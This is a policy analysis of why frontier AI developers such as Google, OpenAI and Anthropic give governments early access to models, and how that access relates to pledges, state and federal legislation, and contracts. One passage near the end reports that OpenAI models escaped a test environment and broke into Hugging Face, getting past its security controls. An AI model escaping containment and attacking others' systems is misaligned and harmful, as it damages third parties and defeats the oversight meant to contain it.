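Google, the only company that had given early access by April 2024, was the target of the next protest. Google and other developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks and to disclose how governments were involved in testing, "if at all". A developer could keep that promise without ever showing a government a model, as long as it disclosed that it hadn't.

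On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, advertising the model as beating its rivals by "meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) judged the missing report a breach of the company's 2023 White House pledge to publish reports on major new models. Google published a brief model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model, 22 days after the release. In a longer version on 28 April, Google disclosed that outsiders had tested the model but did not name them. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the release had been "experimental", but by then Google had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

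PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses Google of "a troubling breach of trust". It asks the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name the government agencies that tested each model, with the dates. The campaign group published the letter on 29 August with the signatures of 60 parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, and three more have signed since.

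*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind spokesperson's reply that the company was keeping its commitments. The spokesperson said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by UK AISI. Google also told TIME, however, that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after 25 March. Most readers of the spokesperson's statement would assume that the institute had seen the model before the public did. The argument over the word "deployment" therefore mattered, because a company that calls a mass release an experiment can say that officials tested the model during development, even when millions of people are already using it.

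Google had not broken the Seoul commitments by withholding access, because they did not oblige it to give governments any. The complaint about disclosure is stronger, because Google had promised to explain what part governments played and did so only after five months and a second enquiry from journalists. Its best defence is that the passages the parliamentarians quoted set no deadline.

Google gave the institute the model but did not answer a press enquiry about it. A company looking for public credit would have advertised the institute's involvement. Google's silence would make sense if it cared more about goodwill with officials than about its public reputation, although it may also have been reluctant to admit how late the access came.

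Other developers had similar lapses. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI had released Grok 4 in July without a report. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In all these cases the developers failed to inform the public, but officials may have known more. That September, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described OpenAI and Anthropic as working on "cosier relationships" with testing bodies while campaigners worried about Google's public commitments.

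Google has since done better, at least with officials. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Pichai's launch announcement in November 2025, listed UK AISI among those that had received early access, though without dates. Three weeks later, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a memorandum that extended Google DeepMind's work with the institute from testing to wider research. The parliamentarians' letter was less than four months old, so it evidently did the company little harm with the government. In May 2026, NIST announced an agreement with CAISI that gave Google a formal testing relationship in Washington as well. British access has not been secure since then, but the American government requested the interruption of September 2026.

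### What independent scorecards found

Two independent scorecards record which developers share models with governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what each had published by the end of 2024. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, on the basis of their memoranda with the American institute. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies and asked them who had tested a particular recent model before release.

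| Developer | Credit for sharing with government, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Government testers named for a recent model, mid-2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Overall safety grade, mid-2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | UK AISI (Claude Opus 4.7) | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | CAISI and UK AISI (GPT-5.5) | C |
| Google | No | None (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | C |
| Meta | No | None (Muse Spark) | D+ |
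| xAI | Not scored | None (Grok 4.1) | F |
| Mistral AI | Not scored | None (Mistral Large 3) | F |

A government may have had access to a model even where the table shows a gap, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed themselves. Google got no credit for Gemini Ultra, which the British institute had tested without any announcement. Anthropic did not name CAISI as a tester of Opus 4.7, although the two had an agreement. CAISI may not have tested that model, or may have wanted its work kept quiet. Google and Meta both named private testers, including Apollo Research, so they were not avoiding outside testers altogether.

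The 2024 column is odd too, because OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for signing memoranda that allowed the American institute to test their models, not for confirmed testing. Both companies had given the institute access by then. But if careful academic researchers gave credit for a signed agreement, busy officials could easily do the same.

Judging roughly by the grades, a pledge is weak evidence that a company is careful. All six companies in the table took part in the Bletchley meeting on testing, and two and a half years later their grades ranged from C+ to F. This is unsurprising, since attending and agreeing required so little of them. Signing the White House commitments was hardly better evidence, as signatories' scores for keeping them ranged from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI).

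Signing early may have been a slightly stronger signal that a company would follow through. The seven companies that accepted the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. But the White House had started with the biggest model developers, and some of the later signatories barely build models.

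Delivery looks more informative. The two companies that named a government tester in 2026 also had the two highest overall scores. This may be weak evidence, since it rests on only two companies and outside testing was itself one of the 37 things the reviewers considered.

Even the access given so far has been modest. For GPT-5.5, the longest continuous access OpenAI gave any outside evaluator was between two and three weeks, and the outside tests finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority if testing shows a model is too dangerous to deploy. A developer that mainly wanted officials to trust it could easily adopt such a policy.

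Companies have meanwhile backed away from more demanding promises. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments have a durable replacement. Yet government testing agreements multiplied in the same period. A company that pauses alone could lose its place in the market, whereas a few weeks of testing by people who cannot stop the launch is a much smaller burden and still pleases officials.

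### Credit before delivery

Companies earned praise for their pledges before they kept them. Sunak presented the 2023 promise as an achievement while his own staff were still trying to establish what it covered. It is much harder to show that the pledges led to more lenient treatment. Sunak's Conservatives favoured light regulation anyway. By the spring of 2024, when companies had still not provided most of the promised models, his government was talking about "targeted, binding requirements" for frontier AI. Labour won that year's election promising binding rules, then delayed them, reportedly to stay closer to the Trump administration. Nothing suggests that either government based its decision on which companies had handed over models.

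There is no public sign that Politico's report hurt the companies' standing with officials. It should have done so if officials had been lenient because they believed signatories were careful. The institute kept working with the companies, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, explained to TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs." He added that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. Ministers also had reason to be tactful, because the companies could expand or withdraw an industry that Britain hoped would help its struggling economy.

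This looks more like dependence than trust. An official who goes easy on a developer for fear of losing access may have no opinion of how careful the developer is. The developer gets leniency either way, but here it gets it because it could stop cooperating, and a careless developer could do that too. British officials were in this position once they stopped seeking access to the models' weights.

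The American government has much more power over developers and less need to keep them happy. Anthropic had given it access for well over a year and still lost official favour in 2026. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI nevertheless signed with CAISI within months, which suggests that goodwill was not the main benefit they expected from early access.

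## Shaping or forestalling legislation

Goodwill from officials helps a developer only where they have discretion. A law binds the company regardless of that goodwill, so a developer may care more about what legislators write. Early access could affect legislation in four ways, which are easy to confuse because companies often pursue several at once.

Under federal preemption, federal law displaces US state law. If Congress passed a law on frontier models and barred states from regulating them, California could no longer enforce its own law. A developer might offer the federal government access in the hope of getting such a law. A safe harbour leaves the state law in place but treats a company as compliant if it meets another stated condition, such as signing a testing agreement. Forestalling legislation means acting voluntarily to make a law less likely, later or weaker. This can work without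 any agreement with legislators, because they may decide that the problem is already being handled. A developer's practices can also become the template for a future law. If legislators copy what the company already does, it can comply with few changes while its rivals adapt.

A developer that wanted to forestall a law would oppose bills and argue that its testing agreements make them unnecessary. One that wanted legislators to base the law on its own practice would support bills that resembled that practice, and might even ask them to make testing compulsory. A developer seeking preemption could accept a fairly demanding federal law as long as it overrode state laws.

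### OpenAI's offer to the White House

OpenAI provides the most direct evidence of motive. In February 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The next month Chris Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent 15 pages of proposals, with a first section headed "Preemption". OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership that would "extend the tradition of government receiving learnings and access". In exchange, the federal government would give companies relief from the 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year.

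The Commerce Department would run the scheme, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, and companies would have a single "front door" to the federal government. Agencies would test models on their own secure premises, share classified intelligence about threats, and protect any information companies gave them. Participating companies would receive liability protections, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models.

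OpenAI was unclear about how much relief it wanted. The 781 bills covered far more than frontier models. Insurance Journal, which carried Bloomberg's report on the submission, noted that states were considering measures on subjects from deepfakes to bias. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't show whether it treats job applicants fairly, so giving developers relief from every bill in exchange for such testing would have been bad for the public. Relief from rules on frontier security is easier to defend. OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it six months before the submission, so OpenAI was trying to guard against similar bills in the future.

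Lehane told Bloomberg that part of the incentive for letting the institute review models "ought to be that you don't have to go through the state stuff". He added that state rules would be nowhere near as good as federal ones.

He was describing an incentive he wanted the government to create, not explaining why OpenAI already cooperated. The company had signed its agreement with the American institute in August 2024 without any such reward. The submission therefore shows that OpenAI saw access as something it could trade, but not that it would have refused access without a reward. Companies also tend to ask for a lot in submissions like this.

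The White House couldn't have delivered the main reward, preemption of state AI laws, on its own. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preempting state laws "will require an act of Congress". In December 2025, when President Trump was about to issue an order against state AI laws, National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* drew attention to the footnote and predicted that anyone challenging the order would quote it. A company's opinion doesn't settle a constitutional question, so the footnote probably matters less in court than as evidence that OpenAI knew the officials it was courting could at most press Congress to act. The White House later asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

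### What OpenAI asked of California, and what it got

While Congress remained undecided, OpenAI appealed directly to California, whose legislature was considering SB 53, a narrower successor to the vetoed bill. In a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it either entered a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency or signed a parallel framework such as the European Union's Code of Practice. The Code sets out one way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The company's public post about the letter, OpenAI (2025), named CAISI as an example of a relevant federal agency.

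In its letter, OpenAI requested a safe harbour that would have let it meet California's requirements without doing anything new. The company pointed out that it had committed to evaluations with CAISI and had announced that it would sign the European code.

The condition was also weak. A developer would have qualified by signing an agreement, regardless of what CAISI found or how late it received the model. California would have accepted an unpublished promise in place of duties it could enforce.

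Lehane also argued, as OpenAI has elsewhere, that states lack federal agencies' expertise in testing. But SB 53 concerned what developers must publish and report. It didn't require California to test models, and a state can receive incident reports without that expertise.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes how far outside evaluators were involved. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns. It doesn't require developers to give any government an unreleased model.

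OpenAI got a much narrower safe harbour than it had asked for. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document, and does so, complies with the incident-reporting section of California's law. A testing agreement with CAISI is not a law, regulation or guidance document, so it cannot be designated, and it does not satisfy the law's other duties.

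OpenAI kept working with CAISI after California had turned down most of its request. This counts against the idea that OpenAI gave access only in exchange for relief from state law. But OpenAI may still have been hoping for broader relief from Congress, and ending the partnership would have weakened its case there.

### When volunteering pays

Economists have studied this kind of behaviour among polluters. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli, 1998) models a regulator and a polluter who bargain under the threat of a law. The polluter agrees to clean up if it expects waiting to cost more. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, 2000) models citizens who might campaign for a law. Campaigning takes time and money, so companies can sometimes clean up just enough that citizens decide a campaign isn't worthwhile.

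The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to give early access. Suppose that without the voluntary step a law has probability p of passing and would cost the developer L. With the step, the probability is q and the cost is L′. If the step itself costs v, the developer gains by volunteering when

v < pL − qL′.

Suppose a developer thinks a law has a 50% chance of passing and would cost it 100. If it volunteers early access, the chance falls to 30%, and any law that passes would be milder and cost it 60. The law's expected cost drops from 0.5 × 100 = 50 to 0.3 × 60 = 18, so the developer gains by volunteering if doing so costs less than 50 − 18 = 32.

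Making the law less likely would save the developer 20 on its own, as would making it milder. Doing both saves 32 instead of 40, because a milder law saves nothing if no law passes.

Giving early access costs little compared with redesigning a factory. Suppose a law would cost a developer 100 whether or not it had given access, and giving access costs 2. The developer gains if access lowers the chance of the law passing by more than two percentage points. Almost any developer could believe access would do that, so the motive is plausible. It is also hard to detect, because an effect that small would not be visible in how legislators voted.

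#### Why some developers wait

A milder law helps every developer, including those that gave no access. Suppose there are five developers, and each one that volunteers access lowers everyone's expected cost by 6.4. Volunteering costs 10, so a developer that acts alone loses more than it saves. If all five volunteer, each saves 32 and ends up 22 better off. But any one of them would do better by dropping out, because it would still save 25.6 from the others' efforts without paying the 10.

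Legislators could address this problem by threatening to legislate unless every developer joins. The government could also reserve the reward for developers that take part, as OpenAI proposed in 2025 when it asked for protection for "participating companies". Such a safe harbour would give a reluctant rival a reason to sign. A third solution is to require every developer by law to take the test.

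The American agreements partly fit this pattern. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed about 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic. If the first two agreements eased legislators' concerns at all, the other three companies benefited before they signed. But they may have had other reasons to wait, and NIST hasn't disclosed whether it asked them earlier.

#### When the public gains

Voluntary testing benefits the public only if it is worth more than what the public loses through weaker or less likely legislation. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a full law worth 80 to the public, for an expected value of 40. If developers volunteer, this becomes a 30% chance of a milder law worth 50, for an expected value of 15. The public then comes out ahead only if the testing is worth more than 25. Developers have no reason to aim for that figure, and will look for the least burdensome step that makes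 strict legislation less likely.

Segerson and Miceli found that the result depends on how strong the threat is and who has the bargaining power, so a weak threat tends to produce a weak agreement. Maxwell and colleagues were more optimistic and identified conditions under which everyone gains, because citizens who could have campaigned chose not to and nobody had to pay for a political fight. They also found that American companies reduced toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, which suggests that companies respond to the threat of regulation.

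That optimism does not apply well to early access. Citizens can sensibly give up a law only if they know what they are getting in return, and outsiders can't read the testing agreements. Factories report their emissions, but no outsider knows how many days CAISI had with a given model. In the states, preemption removes the citizens' choice altogether, because campaigning for a stricter California law achieves nothing once Congress has preempted such laws.

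Developers can fairly reply that a law can also be bad. If fifty states adopted conflicting definitions and deadlines, much of the cost of compliance would go to lawyers and paperwork, and the public would lose little if developers avoided it.

The model also predicts that developers should stop giving access once the threat has passed, since they would have no law left to prevent. They haven't stopped. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month after the first American agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept giving the institute models. In Britain, Labour delayed the binding rules it had promised, and the companies' work with UK AISI grew. A cautious company might keep giving access in case the threat returned, but a wish to forestall legislation can't easily explain the growth.

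### From voluntary access to a compulsory test

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that Congress make CAISI permanent, give it enough money and staff, and then require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. The blueprint came out on 2 June, in the same week as a White House executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing. The proposal was a large change from March 2025, when OpenAI wanted testing to be "purely voluntary and optional".

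Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would recommend fixes but could not approve or block a release. Developers would publish its findings and explain how they had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Once this "comprehensive federal framework" was in place, Congress would preempt state laws that addressed the same frontier risks. OpenAI also dropped its broadest request of 2025 and now wrote that liability rules should not give companies "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harms.

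OpenAI's proposal looks much more like an attempt to provide a template for legislation than an attempt to prevent it. OpenAI already gives CAISI models before release, so the new duty would add little to its burden while forcing rivals that had benefited from such testing without contributing to take part. The law would also limit the government's role in ways that a purely informal arrangement doesn't, chiefly through the deadline and the lack of a veto.

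Those limits had become more valuable by the summer. In July OpenAI complained that officials were testing models before they had finished the rules for doing so. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, wrote that companies needed a "consistent and repeatable" process. In an August policy paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) used stronger terms, describing the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In terms of the model, the alternative to legislation now had a drawback for developers. A developer facing officials who can hold up a launch without explaining why might prefer a compulsory test with a time limit.

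Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, identified the order of events as the weak point. Congress can preempt state laws with one sentence of legislation, but it will take years to work out how to measure whether a developer might lose control of its model. OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop some of these methods with the companies it would measure. If preemption came first, it would remove the state laws before the federal system worked.

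OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place". That could mean either that Congress has passed the law or that CAISI is able to do the job, which could happen several years apart. The requirement also binds only as far as CAISI can keep up with releases, as Khan pointed out. CAISI is so poorly funded that it would probably miss deadlines, and developers would then legally launch untested models.

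She was fairer to OpenAI than many critics. She called the blueprint one of the first comprehensive frameworks from any frontier developer and considered its transparency rules ready to adopt. She also thought government testers might be faster and more independent than the private assessors OpenAI wanted to build up, since there were only about five frontier labs to examine.

### Making the states match

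Congress is slow, so in the July post Lehane proposed an interim approach that OpenAI called "reverse federalism". States would pass laws that mirrored one another until they amounted to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. California, New York and Illinois had already passed such laws. Lehane wrote that the laws should all require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits.

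He didn't want states to test models or manage major national-security risks, and warned that anything beyond the core elements risked "policy creep". So under OpenAI's plan, only the federal government would get early access, and its expertise was a reason for states to do less.

The post differs from the March 2025 submission, which treated state bills as a burden that would benefit China. By July 2026 three large states had passed laws anyway, and OpenAI was praising them. It had accepted the laws it couldn't prevent and was trying to stop the next state from going further. This is still influence over legislation, but a developer pursuing it has to comply with real duties.

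The states' laws suited the industry reasonably well. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Much of the laws' content evidently came from companies' voluntary practices. Early access was the exception, because none of the three laws depends on a state agency testing an unreleased model.

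### How other conduct fits

Anthropic gave the same institutes the same kind of access as OpenAI but took a different position on legislation. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote. Earlier that year, Congress had considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called the ban "too blunt" and wanted Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release.

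The timing of the first American agreements doesn't show that companies signed them to forestall state law, since only one of the two signers opposed the California bill. NIST announced the agreements on 29 August 2024, the day after SB 1047 passed the California Assembly. OpenAI had opposed the bill, arguing that Washington should handle frontier safety, and an agreement with a federal tester helped that argument. Anthropic signed the same day, but it had told Newsom a week earlier that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

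Anthropic could show its sincerity by supporting SB 53 without changing much, since it already published a safety framework and reports on its models. Its June 2026 proposal would constrain it more. Khan contrasted this proposal with OpenAI's because Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or reverse deployments that failed a test, as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. A developer that gave early access only as a substitute for regulation wouldn't suggest giving the testing body regulatory power.

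In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* connected the request to an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No disclosure rule applied because the models were unreleased. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The main example of such an incident was a model bypassing a third party's security controls.

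*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the request as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer fewer rules. The request may still have been self-interested, because OpenAI would have had to monitor such models more closely after the break-in anyway, and a law would make its competitors do so too. It also gave the company something constructive to say after the incidents. Even so, the request shows a gap in the bargain OpenAI had proposed a year earlier. If California had accepted a CAISI agreement as compliance, a developer could have satisfied state law while its unreleased models were attacking someone else's computers.

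### The bills in Congress

Developers' positions on actual bills should be more revealing than their blueprints, because a bill contains compromises. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a House draft, the Great American AI Act. They reworked its frontier-safety parts over seven weeks and introduced the result in July, as Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a separate bill that three senators were negotiating in September.

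| Proposal | Who would examine models or developers | What would happen to state law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI, before release, without power to block | Congress would displace state laws on the same frontier risks |
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June 2026 | A voluntary federal testing programme | A three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate model development |
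| FRONTIER Act, House bill, July 2026 | Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | Narrower displacement than in the June draft |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Still in dispute, but the government could block unsafe models | The federal law would override state AI laws |

The June draft came closest to writing existing practice into law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that it included a voluntary federal testing programme alongside a clause preempting state law. This resembled the exchange OpenAI had proposed in 2025, except that the preemption would have covered every developer, whether or not it volunteered for testing.

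Lehane called the work of Obernolte and Trahan "a productive step forward" on 15 July and found many provisions worth supporting. Others objected to the draft's preemption of state law, the same clause that made it attractive to developers. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

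After the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause, Bullock called the FRONTIER Act by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. Representative Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions from researchers and advocacy groups, includes his praise but quotes no frontier developer. OpenAI's favorable comments in July were about the earlier version, which had broader preemption, so they don't show whether the company would accept the narrower one.

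The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives licensed private organisations the main role in examining developers. They would assess those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Act also defines "deploy" to exclude handing a model to a third party mainly for evaluation. This small exclusion is useful for early access because, without it, a developer that showed an unfinished model to an outside tester might have triggered the duties that come with a launch, and would have had a reason to wait.

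The bill's timetable shows how the gaps that worry Khan could arise. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write the main regulations, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. If state laws lost their force on the day of enactment, many months could pass with neither system working. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

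The Senate negotiators' draft would go further than either House text. It would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain models, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Senator Amy Klobuchar, according to Stan, wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts to test their models, which would turn early access into a legal obligation.

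Legislators seem to have acted mainly because of events that voluntary testing hadn't prevented. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a resigning Anthropic researcher's warnings had jolted some of them. Gold's sources said the Senate bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that OpenAI was lobbying Congress to act, both publicly and privately. This doesn't mean OpenAI backed the Senate bill, whose text was still unpublished in mid-September.

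The news site Punchbowl reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the Senate agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic reportedly wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, court orders that could stop a company from acting.

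This seems to clash with Anthropic's proposal to let the government block models, but the two may be compatible, because a power to stop a model that has failed a defined test is narrower than a standing power to go to court. After June's export restrictions, the company could also reasonably be wary of giving the Commerce Department an open-ended power. But it's common to support strong regulation in principle and resist the version that might pass. The report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

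### Whether the exchange is a fair one

Dean Ball, a policy researcher outside the companies who spent part of 2025 in the White House science office, offered the best defence of trading legal relief for oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, certify developers who choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing a model. Ball included "providing models to government for pre-deployment testing" among the safeguards that such a system should encourage.

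Ball argued that governments often secure good conduct by offering benefits as well as threatening fines, and that AI changes too quickly for a central regulator to keep its rules up to date. An optional scheme also has to attract companies, which discourages pointless requirements. On this view, there is nothing shameful about Lehane's "incentive", because if legal protection brings in a developer that would otherwise refuse testing, the public gains testing it would not have had.

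Ball's conditions are also a good argument against OpenAI's request to California. In his scheme a developer earns protection by meeting a heightened standard of care, which an outside body checks, whereas OpenAI asked for entering an agreement to count as compliance. His protection covers lawsuits over customers' misuse and leaves consumer-protection and civil-rights law in place, but many of the 781 bills in OpenAI's submission had nothing to do with frontier risks. He also wanted safeguards against regulators and companies lowering standards together, and a private agreement between a developer and one small agency offers few.

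Much of the disagreement is about whether federal testing can replace the duties in state laws. It can replace some of them. A state would be worse than CAISI at testing models for weapons knowledge, and making a company go through both tests would waste time. But CAISI can't protect a whistleblower or publish a developer's safety framework, and a good test result in May doesn't replace a report that a model escaped its test environment in July. A developer that offers early access in exchange for relief from those duties isn't offering a substitute for them.

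A safe harbour gives the government some leverage, because a developer that stops cooperating loses its protection and becomes subject to the state law again. If Congress preempts the state laws outright, a developer can stop voluntary testing and keep the relief, unless the federal law requires testing. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint addresses this problem better than its 2025 submission did, provided that CAISI has the money and staff to carry out the tests on time.

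## Government contracts and national-security favour

A government that tests a model may also want to buy it, and the US government is one of the world's largest buyers of technology. The commercial motive for giving early access is partly revenue from ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies, and partly favourable treatment by officials who decide whether a company may export a product, handle secrets or get power for a data centre.

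A developer could sensibly trade access only for decisions that officials make one company at a time, such as contracts, export licences and security clearances. In OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, Lehane asked for new transmission lines, faster permits for power plants, and an end to caps on the computing power that friendly countries could import. Policies like these help the whole industry, so they could not work as a reward for one developer's access. In May 2025, when the Commerce Department abandoned the export rule containing those caps, developers without a testing agreement benefited as much as those with one.

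Contracts are the easiest of these to check, because governments usually announce them. Officials seldom explain why they approved one company's licence quickly and kept another company waiting.

### How a test could lead to a sale

Officials learn what a product can do by testing it. Specialists from several agencies take part in CAISI's work, and a specialist who has spent weeks testing a model may want to use it for other tasks when it goes on sale. But evaluators spend those weeks looking for faults, which will leave some of them less keen to buy, and few of them choose their agency's software.

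Testing may also leave a developer with cleared staff and useful contacts. Engineers need security clearances to help with CAISI's classified tests, and the company needs a facility clearance, the government's permission to work with classified material. Lehane complained that getting a facility clearance can take a year or longer. A developer that applies in order to take part in testing will be ready to bid for classified work before a rival that waits. This advantage is plausible, but outsiders can't count how many clearances began that way, and it lasts only until the rival gets its own.

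Government testing may also reassure buyers. If a new AI system leaks data, the procurement official who bought it will have to justify the purchase, and "our own specialists tested it" is a respectable answer. Beyond the procurement advantage, RUSI sees early-access status as a possible "moat" that keeps competitors out. It thinks the label of trusted partner may have commercial value too. Under the White House's 2026 scheme, a trusted partner is an organisation allowed to use certain powerful models before general release.

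RUSI gives no figures to support this judgement, and the value may be modest. Since neither institute certifies models or publishes every result, a buyer may learn only that a test took place. The status also loses value as more companies gain it. Five developers had agreements with CAISI after May 2026, so an agreement could no longer help Google win a contract over OpenAI. It might still help either of them against a start-up whose models no government has tested.

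Preferring a tested model is often good purchasing. If CAISI finds that one model resists attack better than another, an agency that handles secrets should buy the better one. The preference is suspicious when the agency favours a company for signing an agreement, whatever the tests found.

### OpenAI's "glide paths"

OpenAI wanted to make the link between testing and contracts official. Its submission listed ways for the government to encourage companies to join the proposed voluntary partnership. One was to create "glide paths for them to contract with the government", including on national-security projects. In the same clause, Lehane asked for strong protection of any information companies shared and fewer barriers to their own internal national-security work.

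OpenAI didn't define "glide path", but it presumably meant an easier route to a contract, not a guaranteed one. Later in the submission, it described what was slowing companies down. A cloud service generally needs approval under a federal security programme called FedRAMP before agencies can use it. Lehane put the wait at 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial world, and saw no clear evidence that the extra time made government data safer. With a wait that long, a model can be out of date before it is approved. OpenAI proposed a faster path for AI tools and temporary waivers that might let agencies start using new services about a year earlier.

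The criteria OpenAI suggested for the faster path seem at odds with the glide-path clause. They included incorporation in the United States, a facility clearance, a recent attempt by outside testers to break into the system, and a model in the top 20 of a recognised benchmark, but not testing by the government's AI institute. OpenAI was asking for easier contracts as a reward for taking part, and also for quicker approval under criteria a developer could meet without showing the institute anything.

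The submission also described a much closer relationship than testing, in which the government would pay OpenAI for custom models that learn from classified data, for work such as secret nuclear tasks or analysing satellite imagery. Such models have no commercial market, and agencies would probably need the weights on their own premises. A company that wants these projects has good reason to be generous with early access, since an agency is unlikely to share its secrets with a developer that won't let officials examine its models.

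Like the request for relief from state laws, the clause came after OpenAI signed its access agreement, so it is weak evidence of why the company signed.

### Whether access and contracts go together

The Pentagon's mid-2025 AI contracts provided a test of whether early access helps developers win government work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each received a contract with the same ceiling of $200 million, OpenAI in June and the others in July. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed access agreements with the American institute almost a year before, while Google and xAI signed theirs about ten months after winning the awards.

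| Developer | First US access agreement | Major government business | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024 | June 2025: Pentagon award, up to $200 million | August 2026: GPT-5.6 models become available to federal agencies |
| Anthropic | August 2024 | July 2025: Pentagon award, up to $200 million | February and March 2026: presidential ban and supply-chain-risk label, both now in litigation |
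| Google | May 2026 | December 2022: share of a Pentagon cloud contract; July 2025: Pentagon award, up to $200 million | May 2026: signs with CAISI after the award |
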